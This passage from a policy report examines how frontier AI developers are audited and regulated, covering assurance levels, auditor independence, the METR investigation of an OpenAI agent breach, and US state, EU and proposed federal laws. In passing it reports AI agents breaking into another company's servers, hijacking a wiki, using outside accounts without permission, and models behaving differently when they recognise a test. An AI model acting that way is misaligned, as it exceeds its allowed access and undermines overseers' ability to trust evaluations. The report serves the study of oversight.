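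Internal auditors can see sensitive information all year without taking it outside the company, which is their main advantage, but they are less independent because they work for the company. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which an in-house head of audit brings in outside specialists. Outside auditors also have a problem with independence, because developers largely decide which auditors get access.

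Internal audit helps a developer prepare for an outside audit but does not replace one. The internal team can keep the records that outside auditors need and check that managers carry out the recommendations. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking frontier developers' governance and controls across the whole company.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

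| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Our tests found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, hidden systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
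| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some view of the model's internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | We repeated the company's tests and got the same results, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models, and authority to examine any system or decision | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
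| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The levels measure confidence, not safety. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

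At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything the tests don't cover. At AAL-2, the auditor must base its conclusions mainly on evidence it has gathered directly, and must confirm that the tested model is the one the company has released. It still assumes that the company isn't actively lying. Only AAL-4 would satisfy someone who thinks the company would exploit any chance to cheat, which is why Brundage and colleagues associate it with treaties between rival states.

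They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily. Practice is still some way behind these goals. METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 look like AAL-1, and the investigation at OpenAI had some of the inside access of a higher level but lasted days instead of months.

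Companies that spend billions of dollars on compute can afford a capacity audit, but it is harder to supply auditors with the access, expertise and methods they need.

### What a negative result means

If a model breaks into Zero Energy, the audit has shown that it can, but a failure shows only that the model didn't succeed with the tools, budget and number of attempts it had. After 12 independent failed attempts, the model's true success rate could still be as high as 22 percent, so an attacker who made more attempts might well get in. With better tools, the rate could be higher still.

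The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. Suppose auditors make 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and it refuses every time. If the safeguard's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If a safeguard failed on 1 percent of requests, auditors would have about a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials. Auditors who see no failures in 300 trials can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, but a million similar requests could still produce up to about 10,000 failures. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, at the same level of confidence. Auditors would need about three million trials without a failure to show that a safeguard fails less than once in a million requests.

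An audit's results cover only requests like the ones the auditors tried. Three hundred versions of one trick don't count as 300 independent trials, and an attacker will look for whatever the auditors missed. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes good behaviour during an audit weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use.

Auditors can strengthen a negative result by using tasks hard enough that failure is informative, but they are running out of such tasks. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant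 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

A sound conclusion can also go out of date quickly. METR (2026) published its summary on Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early version of the model. A developer can change a model's risks without retraining it, for example by giving it a new tool or loosening a filter. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions change. Under their proposal, auditors would review governance once or twice a year, examine each major release or incident as it happens, and use automatic monitoring for everyday changes.

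Long audits are especially likely to fall behind model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite a gap of about 110 days between major releases. An AAL-2 audit that took four months could end after the developer had released the next model. A regulator who wanted the findings before each release would have to delay releases or have auditors start while the model was still in training.

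## Can an auditor be independent of the company it examines?

A frontier developer usually chooses its own auditor, sets the terms and decides what the auditor may see. If the developer pays for the work, it can also decline to hire the auditor again. An auditor that wants another contract therefore has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be.

The small number of developers makes this conflict of interest worse. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from each of five developers. If one leaves over a harsh report, the auditor loses a fifth of its income and has no sixth developer to replace it. But the auditor also has a reason to be strict, since nobody will trust an auditor known to be lenient. Other industries provide much better evidence than AI does on which motive usually has more influence.

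### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a randomised trial on this question in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

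The trial covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, in which they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year they paid more to auditors whose readings had been accurate. The other factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a factory. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

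The factories also polluted less once their auditors reported honestly. Emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical gap between a factory and the average. The dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the biggest cuts. The trial tested several changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### Applying the trial to AI

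Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A government could charge each developer a levy and pay the auditors itself. Five audits at $5 million each would cost less than Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in a day.

Random assignment is harder because evaluators specialise. A team that is good at testing hacking skills may know little about biology or company governance, so a regulator would have to draw at random within each speciality. Some specialities have only two or three qualified teams, so the draw would not be very random, but it would still stop a developer from choosing the friendliest team.

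Repeat measurements would transfer least well to frontier AI. In Gujarat, a second engineer could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second AI evaluator could rerun the first one's tests on a saved copy of the model, which would expose invented results. But frontier AI has no agreed limit to compare the results with, so a regulator would struggle to tell a lenient auditor from one that had made a different judgment.

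### How Enron's auditor gave way

Auditors with a valuable reputation can still give in to a client. Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when its client Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Andersen had approved the accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, such as consulting.

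Those fees were less than 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing Enron, and the scandal did destroy it. But the Houston partners who ran the account depended on it heavily. When Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at the firm, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

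Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A committee of the company's board must now hire the auditor, the partner in charge must change every five years, and the auditor can't sell the company most kinds of consulting. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors, but companies still pay their own auditors.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would make auditors disclose financial ties to developers, standardise contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and require a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several of the co-authors work for evaluators, which would face these rules but would also gain from a larger market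 for audits.

### Who examines frontier developers, and on what terms

METR does not accept payment from developers for its independent assessments, but its investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows that an auditor can face pressure even without a fee. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that OpenAI gave METR free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to run the experiments. METR also says that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though it stands by its conclusions.

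METR deserves credit for being open about this. But if wanting to keep companies cooperative can influence even an auditor that charges nothing, changing who pays will not be enough to make auditors independent. The law required the factories in Gujarat to accept an audit, whereas OpenAI could have refused to let METR in.

OpenAI also set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded its agents' hijacking of the German wiki in May. METR's findings could therefore all be correct and still give the public an incomplete picture. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to Sam Altman in September to ask whether OpenAI had denied the investigators any information, and called for mandatory independent audits. METR describes its access more favourably. The original plan allowed two days on site, but OpenAI invited the team back twice, the second time to provide fuller records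 after METR had pointed out gaps.

OpenAI also partly controlled what METR could publish. METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact anything else not already public. It let METR quote thirty extracts from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report to the company. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

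For the Frontier Risk Report in the spring, each of the four participating developers could decide which parts of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), broader analysis and deeper access allowed METR to state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. A developer can therefore weaken an auditor's conclusions by restricting access, even without editorial control.

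OpenAI has since started a larger programme. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will work on the company's premises: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The programme has protocols for agreeing the scope, settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating).

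NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it breaks the promise but welcomes it because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to let them in. Both points seem right, and the access is limited because a company that volunteers for an audit can also decide its scope.

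Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use. Without a fixed deadline, though, a company could delay publication of an embarrassing finding until a newer model had made it less relevant.

Outsiders do publish findings unfavorable to developers. Representative Casar's office cites an August disclosure by AISI that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had used real external accounts and services without permission during security tests. Irregular, a private company that tests OpenAI's models, identified a separate incident.

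There are few auditors, and the same groups keep examining the same companies. METR published reviews of work by both Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2025, and another for Anthropic in March 2026. AISI advertised more than 100 technical staff in 2025, but private teams send only a few people to each job. In the Hugging Face investigation, the three researchers had a few weeks to get through about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. A team that small can't easily check what the company tells it, so it depends more on the company's goodwill.

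### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside auditors also depend on employees who will talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was METR's technical contact (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

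OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the details.

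Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

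In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about GPT-6 Astra to the press or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They said colleagues were now afraid to speak up, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may have good reasons to dismiss someone who passes confidential material to an auditor outside the agreed channels, and Korbak's account doesn't rule that out, because he says OpenAI objected to how he communicated. But OpenAI's account is hard to judge without knowing which rules it says he broke. The researchers' worst fear about METR has not come true, since OpenAI chose METR for its new programme less than six weeks after the letter.

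The effect on other employees may matter more than the facts of the case. An engineer who saw METR's main contact escorted from the building may answer an auditor's questions more cautiously, even if OpenAI was justified. An audit contract could reduce this problem by stating what staff may share, letting auditors interview them without managers present, and requiring the company to give its reasons to an independent body if it dismisses someone who dealt with the auditor.

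### Government assessors or certified private ones

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law under which large developers would hire an independent auditor every year and CAISI would certify private assessors. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) asks why the assessors should be private. The US government certifies private firms to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to check. Khan argues that the government could examine frontier developers directly because there are only about five. It could probably start sooner, because there are hardly any qualified private auditors, and its assessors would not depend on the developers for their pay.

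The workload looks manageable for a government. If five developers each made a major release every 110 days, there would be about 17 releases a year. If each assessment took ten specialists three months, the government would need about 42 specialists. Khan accepts that the number of assessments could grow as developers release more versions and use more models internally, and considers a mix of government and private assessors reasonable.

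Those specialists would be hard to hire because federal agencies can't match what developers pay, even when they have the money. Khan notes that a draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, which would more than cover 42 salaries at almost any level. The special hiring powers OpenAI suggests would speed up recruitment but wouldn't close the pay gap. Private non-profits have more freedom over salaries, but they recruit from the same small group of people.

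Many of these people have worked for a frontier developer or may want to later, which gives them a reason not to offend a future employer. Khan thinks movement between developers and assessors is almost unavoidable, because hardly anyone else has the expertise, and recommends waiting periods and rules that keep assessors away from their former employers. Strict rules would shrink the supply of assessors further, because a two-year ban on working for a developer would be a serious drawback for a researcher whose skills may be out of date when it ends.

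Government has a clear advantage in testing for weapons risks. Officials who know how real biological or nuclear weapons programmes work can judge whether a model's answer would help one, and they can't share that knowledge freely with a private auditor. But CAISI would need security clearances for its staff, secure computers, and arrangements to receive classified material from other agencies. Khan finds that many of these arrangements don't yet exist.

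Political pressure is the main argument against relying on government alone. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry. When the department renamed the centre in 2025, it told CAISI both to test models and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A government that wants to stay ahead of China, or that buys a developer's products for its own agencies, may not welcome a report that the developer's model is unsafe. It could also use a harsh assessment to punish a company it dislikes.

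Officials can also come to depend on a company's expertise. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the 737 MAX's certification on its behalf, and Boeing did not fully inform it about new flight-control software. That software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. CAISI could end up in a similar position under OpenAI's proposal, which would have it develop its test methods with the developers and rely partly on measurements they supply. Khan would let developers contribute to the methods, but CAISI would publish them, have outsiders validate them and make the final decision on their content.

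A government could also copy Gujarat more closely by choosing and paying private auditors itself, while its own staff handled the classified tests. Developers could not drop an auditor they disliked, and officials would find it harder to suppress a finding that a private team had also reached. A private team could still lose government work if it embarrassed officials, so the law would need to set how auditors are assigned and guarantee that their findings are published. It would also have to give auditors a right of access, or they would need the developer's permission to do their work.

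## What does the law now require of the largest developers?

Illinois is the only US state that requires regular outside audits of frontier developers, and its requirement doesn't begin until 2028. In December 2026, American law mostly required these companies to disclose information. They had to publish their plans for managing severe risks, describe each new model, and tell a public body when something went badly wrong. The European Union requires more, and its fines can be far larger.

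### Three states and the European Union

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. The EU covers the same companies through the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
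| Who has the main duties | Developers of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP with over $500 million in revenue the year before | As in California | As in California | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, or that the Commission designates, whatever their revenue |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | As in California | As in California | A summary of the training data |
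| What they must report to government | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use | Serious incidents without undue delay; any model that passes the threshold, within two weeks |
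| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | No regular audit, but the Commission can examine a model |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a role for the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

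The other two states modelled their laws on California's. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt, or do over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

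A developer must follow its framework, but it decides most of what it promises there. For example, it must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any. It can also weaken a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument for letting companies write their own rules at first. But because vague promises are hard to break, letting companies write the rules also gives them a reason to keep them vague.

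The duty to report incidents is narrower than it looks. California counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk of the kind defined above actually causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result
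- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face breach caused no known death or injury and far less than $1 billion of damage, so SB 53 could cover it only as a case of a model deceiving its developer. OpenAI could argue that its agents broke out without deceiving anyone at the company. A developer might therefore lose control of hundreds of agents, see them break into another company's servers, and have no duty under SB 53 to report it.

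The law exempts individual reports from California's public records act, so the public won't see them. From 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an anonymised summary each year. Developers below the revenue line must also report incidents and describe new models, but the law's section on penalties covers only large developers.

New York's law was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and signed those changes into law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The amended act also lacks the prohibition,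 included in the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Accounts differ on who enforces New York's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the state's Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking and enforcement powers, while MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the attorney general is the only enforcer in all three states. Both say the attorney general can sue, and neither describes a right for injured people to do so.

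### The Illinois audit

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the date as 6 July, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives it as 7 July.

From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. Latham & Watkins calls this a compliance audit, which covers less than the capacity audits described earlier. The auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require. If the framework's standard is low, a company can meet it and pass even if its model is dangerous. But the act gives auditors a legal basis for access and sets rules for publishing the results, which no voluntary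 arrangement can guarantee.

Some of the other duties also start late. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2028 as the start date for the framework requirement, alongside the audits, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives the same date for transparency reports. The requirements that start in January 2027 are mainly whistleblower protections and a disclosure statement to the state. MultiState sees the delay as time to train auditors.

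California has passed two laws about AI auditors, but neither requires frontier developers to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may audit a company's controls for complying with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) lists California as the third state with a law on independent verification of AI, after Connecticut and Virginia.

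### What the EU adds

In addition to disclosure, the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test each model, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce the systemic risks, and to protect the model and its hardware against intruders. These duties apply to American companies that offer a model in the EU. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

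The act gives little detail on how much testing is enough, so the Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Companies can show compliance by following the code. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find a qualified evaluator. They also agree to report within five days any serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

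A model that a company uses only internally may fall outside the EU AI Act, which mostly covers models on the EU market. California's law is stronger on this point, since it expressly covers internal use.

### The penalties beside a developer's revenue

Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by October 2026, according to a report linked in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). An annual rate takes recent sales and scales them up to a full year. At that rate the company earns about $124,000 a minute:

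$65 billion ÷ (365 × 24 × 60 minutes) ≈ $124,000

| Penalty | Share of $65 billion | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; first violation in New York or Illinois) | 0.0015 percent | 8 minutes |
| $3 million (later violation in New York or Illinois) | 0.0046 percent | 24 minutes |
| 3 percent of turnover (EU), here $1.95 billion | 3 percent | 11 days |

The EU figure is an upper estimate because the Commission would use the company's turnover in the previous financial year, which is much lower for a fast-growing company.

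California would have to prove 1,950 violations, at the maximum of $1 million each, to match the EU's $1.95 billion. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a court might find many in a single episode. But if each unreported incident counted as one violation, a developer that failed to report 100 incidents would owe at most $100 million, or less than 14 hours of revenue.

Fixed penalties also fall hardest on the smallest companies they cover. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer with revenue just over $500 million, a share 130 times as large as for a company with $65 billion.

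In the hypothetical release at the start, waiting three months for better safeguards cost the developer $200 million. Suppose the developer had promised those safeguards in its published framework but released the model at once without them. California could fine it $1 million for that violation, which would still leave the developer $199 million better off than if it had waited. A possible EU fine of $1.95 billion would outweigh that gain if the developer thought it had more than about a 10 percent chance of having to pay.

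Developers have reasons to obey besides the penalties. A company the state catches lying about safety may lose customers, and its published promises can help a plaintiff show what reasonable care would have been. But these pressures mostly existed before the state laws, and the fines add very little to them.

### The bills in Congress

No federal statute imposes duties like these. An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models. Several members of Congress have proposed stronger measures.

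Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, who wrote the CLAIM Act, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes the 269-page draft. Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue would have to report incidents and describe their models. Those with more than $500 million would also have to publish a framework and hire a CAISI-licensed auditor at least twice a year.

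The draft improves on the state laws in two ways. Its auditors would judge whether a developer's framework is good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, as well as whether the developer follows it. A loss of control would also count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, so the draft would probably cover incidents like the Hugging Face breach.

In return, the draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI, and victims could still sue under product liability and other common law. The *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office adds that state attorneys general would share enforcement with the federal government, so a passive administration couldn't leave the law unenforced on its own. The audit and transparency duties would also expire after three years unless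 Congress renewed them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced one part of the draft as a bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among five original cosponsors. The bill would require model descriptions, risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with further requirements for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI endorsed the independent audits.

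A Senate draft would go further, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters account of talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests, which matters because whoever runs them would supply most of the evidence for blocking a release.

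Two other proposals are less developed or less prominent. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, presented a framework in October, which Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes as a comprehensive plan for "catastrophic" risks. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

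None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, a month after the elections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of them, on audits and incident reports, sounds like the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act and the liability bills will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft and Cantwell's plan a framework, so Congress could not vote on either. The Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September. The sponsors of all four will probably have to start again in the new Congress.

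### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

Both companies say they want binding federal rules, but their June 2026 proposals differed on whether the government should be able to stop a release.

Under the blueprint OpenAI published on 2 June, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. But CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed a legal deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

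Khan concludes that the requirement would constrain developers least when CAISI was busiest. Suppose developers make 17 major releases a year, as estimated earlier, and CAISI has the staff to evaluate only 12 in time. The other five would be released to the public without a completed evaluation. Khan would rather give CAISI a limited extension when it runs late, which would delay those five releases but not indefinitely.

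Under OpenAI's design, no single official could keep a lawful product off the market, which Khan accepts is an advantage. Publishing the findings would also put some pressure on a developer that ignored them, but it doesn't prevent a catastrophe, and damages paid afterwards don't undo the harm. Timing is also a problem, because OpenAI would start the evaluations only once CAISI was ready for them. Khan warns that if Congress overrode state laws before then, developers would for a time face neither set of rules.

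Anthropic's framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, proposed tests modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's and would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed them. This is much closer to how governments treat aircraft and medicines. It also needs a regulator that knows enough to disagree with the manufacturer, which was missing in the 737 MAX case.

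By October Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft bill with a narrower power. Tech Times UK, citing Politico, reports that independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model's release or use.

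The judge could do so only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. Other federal agencies couldn't suspend a model under the framework. The bill would also override some state rules on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation.

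Critics called the proposal autocratic and said it would let technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. The numbers are weak grounds for objection, because California's law already uses the same ones and any legal threshold has to be set somewhere. The word "imminent" is a bigger concern, because California's law requires only a "foreseeable and material" risk. A model that gave terrorists a 1 in 200 chance of carrying out a $100 billion attack in the next few years would pose a foreseeable risk, with $500 million of expected damage, but a judge could easily find that no attack was imminent. The government might then have to wait to suspend the model until it knew of a particular plot, which could be too late to prevent the attack.

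The payment rule is weak too, because a developer could still drop a strict evaluator, as the factories in Gujarat could.

### Duties to disclose, to be examined and not to release

These laws and proposals contain three kinds of duty: developers may have to disclose information, submit to an examination, or withhold a model if they fail. A developer can disclose everything the law asks for without letting anyone check it, and it can fail an examination and still be free to release the model.

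| | Disclose | Be examined by outsiders | Not release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force | None | None |
| New York | From January 2027 | No audit, though a state office will assess developers | None |
| Illinois | In stages from January 2027 | Annual compliance audit from January 2028 | None |
| EU | In force | If the Commission demands it | If the Commission requires it |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Proposed | None |
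| Senate draft | Not settled | Proposed, but by whom is in dispute | Proposed |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Proposed | Proposed, but lapses if CAISI is late | None |
| Anthropic's October bill | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed, by court order |

The EU's powers to examine models and order their withdrawal are the strongest now in force. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the EU market. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine companies that refuse.

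But the Commission doesn't approve models before release, so a dangerous one could be in use for months before officials finished examining it. A developer that had to withdraw a model from the EU market could still sell it elsewhere and use it internally, and withdrawal would do little about weights already published.

The US federal government has used export powers against released models, but no frontier AI law allows it or any state to stop a release. If a developer's own tests showed that a model could cause a catastrophe, the developer would have to summarise the results in its transparency report, which under SB 53 it could publish on the day it released the model.

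## Can the largest developers be bound in practice?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, although no frontier AI law lets an American official stop a release. This is the best evidence so far that a government can bind a frontier developer, but its strength depends on what "bind" means.

A law binds a company in the weakest sense if the company files what the law requires. It binds the company more strongly if it changes how the company builds and tests its models, or lets someone block a model's release.

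Getting large developers to file documents is easiest, because filing costs them almost nothing and anyone can notice a missing safety framework. Missing incident reports are harder to notice, as California's complaint about OpenAI's undisclosed incidents suggests.

It is harder to tell whether a law has changed how a company works, because the company might have made the same change without it. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their filters after government tests, but both had agreed to the tests. In June, Anthropic made a change that it thought unnecessary, which is better evidence.

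### Nineteen days without Fable 5

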